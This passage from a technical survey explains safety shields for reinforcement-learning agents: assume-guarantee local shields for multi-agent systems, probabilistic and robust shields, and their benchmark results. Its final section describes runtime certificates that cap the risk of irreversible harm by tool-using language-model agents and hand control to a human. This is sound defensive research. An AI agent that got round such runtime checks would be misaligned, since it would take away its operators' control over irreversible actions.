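A shield that tracks progress through the plan can work without any observations. In one example, two agents that see nothing reach their targets in three steps without colliding. A shield based only on the current observation could not guide them, because that observation never changes.

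Yang and Yoshida tested two descriptions on small grids with agents that moved at random. On a 4 × 4 grid with nine obstacles, two unshielded agents collided in 73% of runs and reached their targets in the other 27%. The description "enter any safe state, then repeat" prevented all collisions, but the agents reached their targets in only about 5% of runs because the shields often kept them in place. A longer description, with a separate branch for each combination of observations, raised the share of runs that reached the targets to 93% when agents could see two cells away.

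With less information, these shields sometimes had no action they could guarantee was safe. This happened in 33% of runs with two agents that could see nothing and in 41% of runs with three agents that could see one cell away. A designer can calculate the best-case and worst-case probability of such a failure before deployment. The tests counted a collision only when agents entered the same cell, so they did not cover agents swapping cells.

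Synthesis takes a lot of computation with this method too, because each state of the global machine includes a set of states that the system might be in, and a system with N states has 2ᴺ such sets.

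## Local shields that rely on other agents' commitments

Building each local shield directly, from a small model of one agent and what it observes, would take less computation than building a central shield and splitting it. But such a shield has to keep its agent safe whatever the other agents do, which is often impossible. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let each local shield rely on commitments that the other agents' shields enforce. Adalat and colleagues have since extended the idea to agents whose commitments depend on each other.

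### Assume-guarantee reasoning

Both methods use assume-guarantee reasoning, a way to prove that a system is correct by examining its components separately. Rushby (2001), in *Formal Verification of McMillan's Compositional Assume-Guarantee Rule*, traces it to work by Chandy, Misra and Jones in the early 1980s. The notation

⟨A⟩ C ⟨G⟩

means that component C guarantees G whenever it is part of a system in which A holds. Suppose that one component guarantees G₁ without any assumption, and another guarantees G₂ if G₁ holds:

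⟨true⟩ C₁ ⟨G₁⟩  and  ⟨G₁⟩ C₂ ⟨G₂⟩.

Then both guarantees hold when the components run together. Nobody has to examine the combined system.

The argument can fail if each component assumes the other's guarantee. Rushby gives an example with two variables, x and y, that both start at 0. One process waits until y is 1 and then sets x to 1. The other waits until x is 1 and then sets y to 1. If y eventually becomes 1, so does x, and vice versa. But when the processes run together, each waits for the other forever.

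Suppose two drones are next to the same free cell, and each drone's shield assumes that the other shield will prevent a collision. Both shields then let their drones enter the cell, and the drones collide.

### Why a car in a platoon has no local shield

The main example of Brorholt and colleagues is a platoon of n cars driving in a line. They number the cars from back to front, so car 1 is the last one. The environment drives car n, at the front, and a learned agent drives each of the others. Once per second, each agent chooses to slow down by 2 metres per second, keep its speed or speed up by 2 metres per second. Speeds range from 20 metres per second forwards to 10 in reverse. If dᵢ is the gap in metres between car i and the car in front of it, the safety rule is

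G (0 < d₁ < 200 ∧ … ∧ 0 < dₙ₋₁ < 200).

Car i observes only this gap, its own speed and the speed of the car in front.

Suppose that car n and the car behind it both drive at 20 metres per second. If car n brakes for one second while the follower keeps its speed, the gap shrinks by 1 metre and the follower ends up 2 metres per second faster. The follower can then brake, but car n may keep braking until it is reversing at full speed 14 seconds later. The follower stays 2 metres per second faster during that time, so the gap shrinks by another 28 metres, then by 1 more before the speeds match. A local shield can therefore let the follower keep its speed for that first second only if the gap starts at more than 30 metres.

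This calculation assumes that the follower can always brake. In the model, however, two cars that collide are damaged, so they stop and no longer respond to their agents. If car 1 runs into car 2, car 2 can no longer control its gap to car 3, which may drive more than 200 metres away or reverse into it. A local shield for car 2 would have to prevent this whatever car 1 does, so no such shield exists. Every other agent has the same problem except car 1, which has no car behind it. Brorholt and colleagues add that letting a car observe the gap behind it would not help.

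But car 1's shield keeps it from hitting car 2, so car 2's shield can assume that this never happens. With collisions from behind removed from its model, car 2 can always brake, so a local shield exists. That shield keeps car 2 from hitting car 3, which is what car 3's shield needs to assume, and the same argument applies to each car up to car n − 1. This is much as human drivers watch the car in front and trust the driver behind to do the same.

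### The ordered rule

Brorholt and colleagues generalise this argument to any system whose agents can be put in a suitable order. The designer gives each agent i a guarantee φᵢ, such that all the guarantees together imply the global safety rule. Agent i's shield may rely only on the guarantees of agents that come earlier in the order. For each agent, the construction has three steps:

1. Remove from the model every action that could lead to a breach of φ₁, …, φᵢ₋₁.
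2. Reduce the remaining model to the variables that agent i observes. An observation counts as safe only if φᵢ holds in every full state that matches it.
3. Compute an ordinary shield for φᵢ in this smaller model.

In the platoon, the first step requires no computation on the whole system, because leaving collisions from behind out of the three-variable model is enough.

The proof goes through the agents in order. Agent 1's guarantee holds unconditionally, agent 2's holds because agent 1's does, agent 3's holds because the first two do, and so on. Each step relies only on guarantees already proved, so the argument is not circular. The earlier agents' real shields may be stricter than the restriction in step 1, but removing behaviour from a safe system cannot make it unsafe.

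The method works only when the agents can be put in order. On a ring road, every car would have another one behind it, so no car could give the first guarantee.

### Seconds instead of hours

The table shows how long Brorholt and colleagues took to compute central and local shields for the platoon.

| Shield | Upper limit on each gap | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Central, three cars | 200 m | Stopped after 12 hours, less than 3% complete |
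| Central, three cars | 50 m | 78 minutes |
| Local | 50 m | 3 seconds |
| Local | 200 m | 6.5 seconds |

The stopped computation would have taken more than 16 days at a steady pace, even though a platoon of three cars has only two agents. They used the shield that took 6.5 seconds to compute for a platoon of ten cars. All nine agents could share it because the cars are identical and observe the same three variables. If the cars were all different, the designer would need nine shields, but the total computation time would grow only in proportion to the number of cars.

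The cars exchange no messages, and each one needs only information about itself and the car in front. As with split shields, though, the local shields may rule out some safe joint actions, and each car's safety depends on other cars' shields, in this case those of all the cars behind it. If car 1's shield failed and car 1 hit car 2, the assumption behind car 2's shield would be false, and the assumptions for the cars further ahead could then fail in turn.

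### Training the agents one after another

Learning has the same scaling problem as synthesis. A single policy for the ten-car platoon would have to observe ten speeds and nine gaps and choose among 3⁹ = 19,683 joint actions. Brorholt and colleagues instead train one agent at a time, a method they call cascading learning.

The training order depends on which agents affect each other. Agent i depends on agent j if j's choices can change the probability of what i observes. Every car depends on the car in front, because it observes that car's speed. Without shields, it would also depend on the car behind, which might hit it, so the dependencies would form a loop. The shields break the loop by ruling out such collisions. Car n − 1 can therefore train first, while the cars behind it act at random. Its policy then stays fixed while car n − 2 trains, and so on towards the back of the platoon. The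 shields rely on each other in the opposite direction, from back to front.

Because the untrained agents cannot affect what the current agent observes, each agent trains under the same conditions it will later face. Brorholt and colleagues also prove that if each agent's best policy is unique and the agent finds it, the result is Pareto optimal, so replacing any agent's policy would raise the cost of at least one agent. The total cost can still be higher than necessary, since each agent minimises only its own. For example, a car that changes speed abruptly to stay close to the one in front may force the cars behind to keep a larger distance.

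In the tests, a car's cost was the sum of its gaps to the car in front over 100 seconds, so driving closer together lowered the cost. Shielded cars that acted at random had an average total cost of 71,871, or a gap of about 80 metres. A shielded central policy did only slightly better, and more training did not improve it. Shielded agents trained one after another reached a cost of 26,435, or a gap of about 29 metres. Both approaches used the same learning method and the same shields, so the comparison is good evidence for training the agents separately.

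Brorholt and colleagues also trained unshielded agents with MAPPO, a widely used multi-agent algorithm, and added a penalty of 1,600 for every step in an unsafe state. The best of these policies had a cost of 16,854, or about 19 metres per gap, but it kept the gaps small at the risk of a crash. Results varied widely between training runs, and many policies still had costs above 100,000 at the end of training, mainly because of the penalties. These agents differed from the others in both learning algorithm and shielding, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of shielding.

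### A chemical plant

A second case study has more complicated dependencies. Ten production units, each with a storage tank, supply each other and two consumers. Every half second, each unit's agent opens or closes three inlets. Material from other units is free, while outside suppliers' prices vary over time. An agent cannot stop material from flowing out of its tank. Each flow has a random rate between 2.15 and 3.15 litres per second. No tank may reach 50 litres. Units 9 and 10 serve the consumers, so their tanks may never run empty.

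Unit 9 cannot by itself keep its tank from running empty. If the units that feed it run out, it has only one outside supplier, which delivers at most 3.15 litres per second, while consumer A can draw two flows at once, totalling at least 4.3 litres per second.

Brorholt and colleagues solved this by giving every unit the guarantee 0 < vᵢ < 50, where vᵢ is the volume in its tank. For units 1 to 8, this is stricter than the global rule, which lets them run empty. Units 1 to 3 buy all their material from outside, so they need no assumptions about other units. Units 4 and 5 rely on the guarantees of units 1 to 3, and later units rely on those of earlier ones. The ten units needed only two types of shield, one for units with a single outgoing flow and one for units with two. Computing both took less than a second, while computing a central shield was infeasible.

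The guarantees also provided an order for training the agents. As long as the upstream units never run empty, only the consumers affect units 9 and 10, so the agents for those units could be trained first. Agents trained one after another had a cost as low as 172, compared with 292 for a shielded central policy and 291 for the best unshielded MAPPO agents.

### Finding the guarantees

In both case studies, Brorholt and colleagues wrote the guarantees by hand. They call finding guarantees "an art" but argue that natural choices often exist. The platoon's guarantees came directly from its global rule, but in the plant someone had to notice that units 1 to 8 should never run empty, even though the plant's global rule allowed it.

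According to *Compositional Synthesis of Modular Systems* (2021), most algorithms for assume-guarantee synthesis need either assumptions supplied by the user or a set of strategies constructed beforehand. One exception repeatedly refines the assumptions and guarantees until they are compatible.

Another approach uses the contracts of existing components to calculate what a missing component must guarantee. *Computing GR(1) Assume–Guarantee Contracts* (Narter, Zhao and Incer, 2026) does this for specifications in a restricted form of linear temporal logic. In one example, an emergency-braking system, the vehicle follows a commanded speed to within 0.5 metres per second. To stay at least 1 metre from an obstacle d metres away, the vehicle must travel at no more than d − 1 metres per second over the next second. The missing controller must therefore never command more than d − 1.5 metres per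 second. The paper's software computes such requirements automatically, although it sometimes has to approximate the exact answer to keep the result within the logic. The method needs the other components' contracts as input, so it would not by itself determine how to divide a rule among ten learning agents.

### Certifying a whole contract at once

Adalat and colleagues search for the commitments automatically and do not require an order. Each contract gives every agent one obligation, written as a safety rule in linear temporal logic. Each agent's shield may assume that the other agents meet theirs.

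Circular reasoning like this can be valid for safety rules if it proceeds step by step through time. If no car on the ring road has been hit so far, every car can still brake, so its shield can keep it from hitting the car in front during the next second. Since no car has been hit at the start, none ever will be. Rushby gives a computer-checked proof of a general rule of this kind, which the computer scientist Ken McMillan had proposed. Under this rule, if each of two properties can fail only after the other has failed, neither ever fails.

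However, Maier proved in *Compositional Circular Assume-Guarantee Rules Cannot Be Sound and Complete* (2003) that a circular rule cannot be both sound and complete if it only checks components one at a time. A rule is sound if it never leads to a false conclusion, and complete if it applies whenever its premises and conclusion are true. A designer who uses circular arguments must therefore either miss some valid ones or examine the components together. Maier's proof is about verifying finished systems, but designers of shields face much the same choice, and Adalat and colleagues chose to examine all agents together.

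To certify a contract, their algorithm first checks that the obligations together imply the global safety rule. It then translates each obligation into a safety automaton and forms combined states x = (s, q₁, …, qₙ), where s is the environment's state and qᵢ is the state of agent i's automaton.

The algorithm then removes combined states in rounds, much as in the single-agent construction. It starts with the set W₀ of all combined states and computes

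Wₖ₊₁ = { x : no obligation is broken in x, and there are non-empty sets R₁, …, Rₙ such that every joint action in R₁ × … × Rₙ can lead only to states in Wₖ }.

Here Rᵢ is a set of actions for agent i, and R₁ × … × Rₙ is the Cartesian product of these sets. The rounds end when the set W stops changing. The contract passes if the starting state is in W.

During operation, agent i's shield allows the actions in Rᵢ. Any combination of allowed actions leads to another state in W, where each agent again has a set of safe actions, so the agents never break an obligation. This also prevents the collision between two drones whose shields rely on each other, because the algorithm checks the case where both enter the cell. The agents do not need to communicate if each can work out its own set from what it observes.

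Requiring independent sets can limit how many actions the shields allow, but it never causes a contract to fail. If a central controller could keep all the obligations by choosing one joint action in each state, then sets containing only each agent's part of that action would also satisfy the definition.

### The door and the pressure plate

One of the test environments shows what a contract can add. In Pressure Plate, a runner has to pass through two doors to reach a goal. Each door is open only while another agent, called a holder, stands on its plate. The runner must not get trapped, so until it reaches the goal, it must always have a way back through any door it has entered or passed. For doors 0 and 1, the rule is

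G ((¬Z ∧ (I₀ ∨ A₀)) → B₀) ∧ G ((¬Z ∧ (I₁ ∨ A₁)) → B₁),

where ∨ means "or", Z means that the goal has been reached, Iₖ and Aₖ mean that the runner is in door k or beyond it, and Bₖ means that it can get back to the near side.

If the runner's shield must account for anything the holders might do, it can never let the runner enter a door, because a holder might step off its plate at any time and shut the runner in. The runner is then safe but cannot reach the goal.

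The certified contract gives each holder the obligation G Hₖ, where Hₖ means that holder k has not left its plate before the runner reaches the goal. The runner's obligation is the original rule. Once a holder is on its plate, its shield stops it from leaving, and the runner's shield can let the runner through. The holders have less freedom than before, but the team can now complete its task.

### Why the most permissive shield may not be the best

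For a single agent, making a safe shield more permissive can raise but never lower the best reward the agent can achieve. With independent shields, allowing one agent more actions can require allowing another fewer, so the total number of allowed actions is a poor guide to what the team can achieve.

Level-Based Foraging, another of the test environments, is an extreme case. Two agents have to pick up a piece of food that is too heavy for either alone. The safety rule forbids failed attempts, so when both agents are next to the food, either both must try to lift it or neither may. Each agent has five other actions. Independent shields can therefore either forbid lifting and allow the other five, which permits 25 joint actions, or require both agents to lift, which permits only one. A contract that commits both agents to lifting is stricter but more useful, because they can collect the food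 only by lifting together.

A stricter contract can also make coordination easier to learn, because each agent has fewer actions to try and its partners are more predictable. But a more permissive contract often helps. When Yang and Yoshida trained two agents on 3 × 3 grids, the agents reached their targets most often with the less restrictive of two shields, and neither shield let them collide.

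Adalat and colleagues prove that if a library of certified contracts contains one that allows the best safe policy, the best policy available under the library is the best safe policy overall. That contract could be so strict that it allows each agent only its best action in every state. The theorem gives no method for finding such a contract, and the designer usually cannot tell whether the library contains one.

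### Choosing a contract during training

Before training, the algorithm builds its library by trying combinations of short formulas and keeping every contract that passes. During training, a selector looks for the contract under which the team earns the most reward. This is a multi-armed bandit problem because the selector must divide its time between contracts that have done well and contracts it has hardly tried.

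The selector uses one contract for a block of 5 or 10 episodes, depending on the environment, and records the average reward. It first tries every contract in the library. After that, it picks the contract C with the highest value of

μ(C) + β √( log(1 + max(1, N)) / N(C) ),

where μ(C) is the contract's average reward so far, N(C) is the number of blocks that used it, and N is the total number of blocks. The second term favours contracts with few trials, and β sets how strongly. In the foraging task, Adalat and colleagues set β to 0 so that the selector would not keep returning to safe contracts with low rewards.

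Old results become misleading as the agents improve with training, so after each block the selector multiplies all earlier counts and rewards by 0.95. This halves the weight of a result after about 14 blocks.

The selector can change contracts only between episodes. A certified contract is safe from the starting state, but switching contracts mid-episode could leave the agents outside the new contract's winning region. For example, the runner might already be behind a door when the new contract lets the holder leave its plate. With this restriction, every episode is safe whichever contract the selector picks. The agents have to agree on the current contract and share their rewards between blocks, but they don't need to communicate during an episode. Adalat and colleagues do not prove that the selector eventually finds the best contract.

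### Results in six environments

Adalat and colleagues compared 15 algorithm variants in six environments, with three runs of a million steps for each setting. Two variants used contracts. The others included unshielded agents, agents penalized for violations, agents with ordinary shields and agents under central control. The table shows how many contracts the search considered and how many it certified. The last column shows whether independent shields that assume nothing about the other agents could enforce the rule.

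| Environment | Controlled agents | Safety rule | Contracts considered | Contracts certified | Independent shields possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Platoon | 2 | Keep every gap within its limits | 12,001 | 22 | Yes |
| Connector | 2 | Keep reserved routes clear | 4,097 | 81 | No |
| Flatland (trains) | 2 | Avoid deadlocks | 4,097 | 337 | Yes |
| Level-Based Foraging | 2 | Avoid failed attempts to lift food | 4,097 | 390 | Yes |
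| Pressure Plate | 3 | Keep the runner's way back open | 2 | 1 | No |
| RWARE (warehouse) | 2 | Make way for robots carrying requested shelves | 1,369 | 16 | No |

In Connector, for instance, an agent cannot keep its reserved route clear because it cannot make the other agent leave. A contract solves this by committing the other agent to stay off the route. These results show that some coordination tasks need commitments, but not how common such tasks are, since Adalat and colleagues deliberately chose layouts with conflicts over routes and queues.

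Agents with contracts earned more reward than agents with ordinary independent shields, where such shields were possible. The rewards of agents with contracts approached those of a shielded central policy, which sees everything and controls every agent. Training with contracts took no longer than training with ordinary shields, about an hour or less per run, not counting the time to build the library.

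None of the 15 variants used Melcer and colleagues' method, which splits a central shield and so does not require each action to be safe no matter what the other agents do. The experiments therefore show that contracts improve on the strictest kind of independent shield, but not whether they improve on a split central shield.

The selector also had few distinct contracts to choose from. Only one contract passed in Pressure Plate, so the selector had no alternatives there. In each environment, the library retained at most two contracts with obligations stricter than the global rule, and it retained none in the warehouse.

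The search also relies on designers to define the statements from which it builds commitments, such as "this holder has not abandoned its plate" or "this robot has made way in the queue". The algorithm then automates the choice and combination of commitments.

### More agents mean more combined states

The two methods scale very differently. In the platoon, adding a car does not enlarge any local model, because each car still observes only three variables. The contract method has to compute its winning region over the whole environment together with every agent's automaton. Suppose that each drone can be in any of 25 cells and that its obligation needs an automaton with three safe states. The number of combined safe states is then up to

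25ⁿ × 3ⁿ = 75ⁿ,

or 5,625 for two drones and about 5.6 × 10¹⁸ for ten. A central shield for positions alone would have to cover 25ⁿ arrangements, so certifying a contract can take even more work than computing a central shield. The algorithm also has to repeat this work for every candidate whose obligations imply the global rule.

The experiments were correspondingly small. Adalat and colleagues tested a platoon of three cars, with speeds from 0 to 2 metres per second and gaps of up to 20 metres, while Brorholt and colleagues shielded ten cars with a much wider range of speeds and gaps. Adalat and colleagues plan to look for ways to find good contracts without trying every combination. That would leave fewer candidates to certify, but the computation for each would still grow exponentially with the number of agents.

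## Shields that accept a limited probability of failure

The shields described so far rule out every breach the model allows, however unlikely. When chance affects the outcome of actions, this can leave an agent with few permitted actions, and sometimes with no safe action at all. For example, a forklift in a busy warehouse may risk a collision whichever way it turns. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2020) therefore presents a shield that compares the risks of the available actions and blocks only the actions whose risk is too high.

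### Comparing the risks of actions

The risk of an action is the lowest achievable probability of a breach after taking it. It measures the danger that remains even if the agent acts as safely as possible from then on. If m(s) is the lowest achievable probability of a breach from state s, then

risk(s, a) = Σ P(s, a, s′) m(s′),

where the sum runs over all possible next states s′. A program can compute m in rounds. It starts with m = 1 for unsafe states and m = 0 for all others. In each round, it replaces the value of every safe state with the risk of that state's safest action, using the values from the round before. After h rounds, m(s) is the lowest probability of a breach within h steps.

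The shield allows action a in state s if

δ · risk(s, a) ≤ the risk of the safest action in s,

where the designer chooses δ between 0 and 1. At δ = 1 the shield allows only the safest actions, and at δ = 0 it allows everything. At δ = 0.5 it allows up to twice the lowest risk. If three actions have risks of 1%, 1.8% and 6%, it blocks only the last. If the risks are 10%, 18% and 60%, it again blocks only the last, whereas a fixed limit of 5% would leave the agent with no action.

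The rule works badly when the safest action has no risk, because twice zero is zero. Heck and colleagues tested it on models where a perfectly safe policy always existed, and it never allowed a risky action. They also tried an additive version, which allows actions whose risk is up to a fixed amount above the lowest.

### Results in Pac-Man and a warehouse

To compute risks, the designer needs to know how likely other moving objects are to go in each direction. For a shield in the game Pac-Man, Jansen and colleagues estimated these probabilities by counting which way the ghosts turned in small mazes, depending on roughly where Pac-Man was. The shield's model leaves out the dots that Pac-Man collects because they affect only the reward. This reduced the model of one maze from about 10⁵⁰ states to 10¹².

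That was still too many, so they computed risks only for the next 10 steps, ignored ghosts too far away to matter within that time, and handled each state and each ghost separately. They also used a short horizon so that the risks would distinguish good moves from bad ones, because over an unlimited time the probability of getting caught was often 1 whatever Pac-Man did.

The agent earned 10 points for each dot and 500 for clearing the maze, and lost 1 point per step and 500 for getting caught. The table gives averages over 300 training games.

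| Maze | Ghosts | Time to compute the shield | Score without / with shield | Games won without / with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | 584 s | −360 / 535 | 4% / 84% |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | 1,072 s | −196 / 254 | 4% / 40% |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | 3,681 s | −221 / −41 | 1% / 7% |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | 19,941 s | −129 / 340 | 0% / 0% |

The shield helped a lot, but the ghosts still caught Pac-Man in 16% of games in the smallest maze and in every game in the largest. Jansen and colleagues explain that with three or four ghosts, looking 10 steps ahead is not enough to avoid being surrounded. Computing each ghost's risk separately may also understate the danger. In a corridor with a ghost at each end, Pac-Man cannot escape both, but each separate risk is low because Pac-Man can escape either ghost by running towards the other.

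In the warehouse test, a forklift had to deliver packages without hitting other forklifts. The unshielded agent completed 16% of its runs. With a shield at the 2, 4 or 8 crossings nearest the exit, it completed 31%, 59% and 71% respectively. Shielding more than 8 crossings made little difference, so a designer can save computation by shielding only the most dangerous places.

These gains are partly due to a weak learner. The Pac-Man agent, for instance, based its decisions on three facts: the distance to the nearest dot, whether a collision was imminent and whether a ghost was one step away. A better learner might have avoided more ghosts without help.

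If the agent stops making progress, the designer can lower δ for a while and raise it again later. This takes no new computation, because the shield stores the risks themselves.

### Ready-made shields with a fixed threshold

Pranger and Könighofer's TempestPy library uses the same definition of risk but a fixed threshold, so it allows any action whose risk is at most, say, 0.01. The user can change the threshold without recomputing the risks.

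They tested thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 on the slippery tiles beside lava, where the agent had a 10% chance of slipping north or south, depending on the tilt of the tile. The shields made the agent stay away from the lava. Over five training runs, shielded agents on average reached a high reward early and had only a few accidents, while unshielded agents kept falling in.

In another test, the agent had to reach a goal without getting caught by an adversary. The adversary followed a fixed patrol route, but the shield's model allowed for worst-case moves. The threshold was 0, so the shield blocked any action after which the adversary could force a capture. The shielded agent soon learned to reach the goal and kept avoiding the adversary. The unshielded agent never learned to avoid it reliably, and its reward stayed low.

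TempestPy currently lists every state of the model individually, which limits it to small state spaces. Pranger and Könighofer plan to add symbolic methods.

### Why small risks add up

A limit on each decision does not limit the risk of the whole run. Suppose an agent makes 100 decisions, and each time it can choose between a safe action and a gamble with an independent 1% chance of a crash. The risk of each gamble is 1%, because the agent could act safely ever after. A shield with a threshold of 0.01 therefore allows every gamble. An agent that always gambles crashes with probability

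1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

The risk calculation assumes that the agent will act as safely as possible after the current step, but the shield does not enforce this. Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a series of bad choices can lead to a breach with high probability. They mention a stricter definition, which assumes the most dangerous later actions, but warn that it may leave the agent with too few actions or none.

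An example from Heck and colleagues shows that a better shield needs memory. A drone flies a route with two optional shortcuts, followed by a final stretch that it cannot avoid. Each of the three has a 10% chance of a crash, so the total risk is 10% with no shortcut, 19% with one and 27.1% with both. If the limit for the whole run is 20%, the drone may take either shortcut but not both. The shield must therefore remember whether the drone took the first shortcut, because it cannot tell this from the drone's current position. Jansen's rule with δ = 0.5 allows both, because each shortcut raises the risk from 10% to 19%, which is less than double.

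### What a guarantee for the whole run costs

Even a shield with memory cannot, in general, be both safe and fully permissive. Heck and colleagues prove this with a five-state model, which can be illustrated with a drone. A gust carries the drone to an east gate or a west gate with equal probability. At either gate, the drone can land safely or fly on into a wall, and the probability of a crash must not exceed 50%.

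A policy that flies on at only one gate, east or west, crashes half the time, which is within the limit. To leave both of these policies unchanged, the shield must allow flying on at either gate. But it then also allows a policy that flies on at both gates and so always crashes. The shield cannot detect this policy in time, because each run shows what the drone does at only one gate.

A shield therefore has to make some assumption about what the agent would have done if chance had turned out differently. Heck and colleagues define three main options:

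- An **optimistic** shield assumes the safest behaviour everywhere else. It allows flying on at both gates, so it never interferes with a safe policy but does not guarantee the limit.
- A **pessimistic** shield assumes the most dangerous behaviour everywhere else. It blocks flying on at both gates, which guarantees the limit but rules out many safe policies.
- A **saturated** shield guarantees the limit and cannot allow any further policy without breaking it. In the example, it could allow flying on at the east gate only.

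There are usually many saturated shields, and each allows different policies. No known algorithm computes one directly, but Heck and colleagues give a method that gradually approaches one. It starts with a shield that allows only the safest actions. It then takes a choice that the agent has made or proposed, together with everything that happened before it, and tentatively adds it to the allowed choices. If the worst policy that the shield allows is still within the limit, the choice stays. The order in which choices are added matters, because an unimportant choice added early can use up risk that a more useful one needs.

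The method can work from old logs or while the agent runs, but in the second case it must wait until a run ends to update the shield. If the shield could change during a run, it would add "fly on" at whichever gate the drone proposed it, and the drone would always crash.

The table shows results for agents trained to maximise reward without regard to safety, with a limit of 20%. Each cell gives the probability of a breach, followed by the share of the agent's choices that the shield allowed.

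| Task | No shield | Additive limit per decision | Whole-run limit, built while running | No risk allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery management | 47.9% / all | 47.9% / all | 6.2% / 87% | 0% / 77% |
| Drone delivery, 1,859 states | 24.0% / all | 24.0% / all | 16.0% / 54% | 0% / 21% |
| Drone delivery, about 87,000 states | 91.2% / all | 13.9% / 92% | 19.7% / 73% | 0% / 16% |

The additive shield did nothing in the first two tasks. In the third, it stayed within the limit and was more permissive than the guaranteed shield. A per-decision limit can therefore work well, but the designer has to tune it and test the result for each agent. The pessimistic shield was hardly more permissive than one that tolerated no risk.

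The guaranteed shields needed more computation and memory than the additive shield. While running, they handled 700 to 1,800 decisions per second, compared with 2,200 to 3,000 for the additive shield, and used up to 432 MB of additional memory, compared with at most 14 MB. Most robots could meet these computing and memory requirements. A bigger drawback is that the guaranteed shields start out very restrictive. When Heck and colleagues built shields from logs, most came close to their final permissiveness after about 40,000 construction steps.

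The limit on the probability of failure applies to each run separately, so the risk still adds up over many deliveries. The designer also has to choose what counts as a run.

### When the probabilities are unknown

Designers usually have to estimate the transition probabilities from data, and estimates from small samples can be misleading. If a move has never caused a crash in 100 trials, the best single estimate of its crash risk is 0, but a standard 95% confidence interval extends to 3.6%. After 10,000 trials without a crash, the interval still extends to about 0.04%.

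The robust shields of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use such intervals and assume the worst probabilities within them. They also limit the risk of the whole run by carrying a violation budget, which is the probability of a breach that the agent may still incur. Suppose that the current budget is y. For each state s′ that might come next, the agent chooses a new budget v(s′), which must be at least the lowest achievable risk from s′. It may take action a if

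max Σ P(s′) v(s′) ≤ y,

where the maximum covers all probabilities P that fit the intervals for a. An agent that chooses at random between several actions has to satisfy this on average.

The drone with two shortcuts starts with a budget of 20%. A crash uses a budget of 1, so if the drone takes the first shortcut and survives, its remaining budget v must satisfy 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × v ≤ 0.2. This leaves at most 11.1%, and the shield blocks the second shortcut because it needs 19%. If the drone skips the first shortcut, it keeps the full 20% and may take the second.

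Now suppose the designer knows only that each stretch has a crash probability between 5% and 15%. In the worst case, one shortcut and the final stretch have a combined risk of 27.75%, so the shield blocks both shortcuts. With more data, the intervals shrink and the shield can allow more actions.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy their shield allows is safe and that, under certain conditions, the shield does not lower the best reward a safe policy can earn. This is consistent with the impossibility proof of Heck and colleagues because the agent here gives the shield more information. In the example with two gates, the agent must divide its 50% budget before the gust. It can set a budget of 1 for the east gate and 0 for the west, or the reverse, but it cannot set 1 for both. Its choice therefore specifies to the shield in advance at which gate the drone may fly on.

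The experiments used two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world and Pac-Man, with between 10 and 20,000 samples for each action in each state. The robust shields met the required safety level, and as the number of samples grew, rewards approached those earned under a shield that used the true probabilities. Agents under shields based on single estimates often earned high rewards but frequently missed the safety level when samples were few. In a slippery version of Pac-Man, small samples left the intervals so wide that no robust shield existed. Each safety measurement used only 15 test runs, too few to confirm a small probability of failure, so the guarantee depends mainly on the proof.

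An interval also cannot show that an outcome is impossible. The designer must either know which outcomes each action can have or assume that every possible outcome has some minimum probability, so that enough samples would reveal it.

### Learning the probabilities while acting

Sampling every action in every state is reasonable in a simulator, but a real robot would have to try the dangerous actions too. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* instead estimates transition probabilities from whatever the agent does, so the designer only has to specify which transitions are possible. The agent trains under the current shield, and by default the method updates its estimates and the shield every 1,000 episodes.

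This creates a conflict between safety and exploration. Suppose an action's estimated risk is between 10% and 30%, and the limit is 20%. A robust shield uses the upper figure and blocks the action. The agent then never tries it, so the interval stays wide and the shield keeps blocking it, even if the true risk is 10%. An optimistic shield uses the lower figure and allows the action, so the agent learns the risk by taking it.

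By default, the method uses a robust shield, except that in 5% of steps the agent picks a random action from all available ones, whether or not the shield allows it. Without this exception, agents in two of the five test environments missed better routes because they stopped exploring once they had found one that the shield allowed. But the exception also means that the agent is not fully shielded during training.

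Caution could even make the final policy less safe. In a test where one aircraft had to avoid another, the agent found a mediocre route early and gathered data on it. The robust shield then kept the agent on that route because it looked safer than unexplored routes, which had wide intervals. Optimistic shields let the agent explore further.

The adaptive shield sometimes greatly reduced the agent's reward while preventing violations. In the "gravity" environment, the agent had to visit checkpoints without falling into a gravity well. Its final policy under the adaptive shield failed in about 4% of episodes and earned an average reward of 8.27. When the shield used the true probabilities, the agent failed in 4.5% of episodes and earned 19.86. An unshielded agent earned 30.35 but failed in 99.2% of episodes.

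The results also depended on how many steps ahead the shield calculated the risk. In the "crossroads" environment, the agent chose between a safe road and a more rewarding but dangerous one, each 100 steps long.

| Steps ahead | Crossroads: unsafe episodes | Gravity: unsafe episodes | Gravity: reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 40.1% | 47.1% | 24.61 |
| 50 | 40.1% | 13.2% | 19.36 |
| 100 | 0% | 4.0% | 8.27 |
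| 200 | 0% | 1.5% | 1.24 |

With a horizon of 75 steps or fewer, the shield let the agent take the dangerous road. The longer horizons prevented this, but in the gravity environment the agent lost most of its reward. This shield also does not account for risks already taken, so its 5% limit on risk over the next 100 steps does not bound the risk of a longer run.

### Risk certificates for AI agents that use tools

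*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) applies a shield to language models that act by calling software tools. Some calls, such as deleting a database or wiring a payment, are irreversible. The shield limits the probability that an agent causes irreversible harm within a task of at most T tool calls.

The designer reduces the conversation so far to a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent has permission to write files or is inside a protected directory. Each combination of these facts is a state of the model, and each type of tool call is an action. One action, "halt", is always available and hands control to a human. Logs of earlier tasks provide estimates of what each call does, with a margin of error. If the logs contain too few examples of a call, the calculation uses the worst outcome the designer listed as possible.

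The certificate comes from the recursion

Vₖ(s) = max Σ P(s′) Vₖ₋₁(s′),

where the maximum covers every action that the shield allows in s and every set of probabilities within the margin of error. V₀ is 1 for harmful states and 0 for all others, and harmful states keep the value 1 throughout. V_T at the starting state is then an upper limit on the risk of the whole task. Jansen's calculation takes the safest later action at each step, while this one takes the most dangerous action that the shield allows, so small risks cannot add up unnoticed. In the example with 100 gambles, a limit of 5% would let the shield allow gambling at only five of the decisions, since 1 − 0.99⁵ is about 4.9%. The limit holds for any language model behind the shield, so an operator can replace the model without recomputing it.

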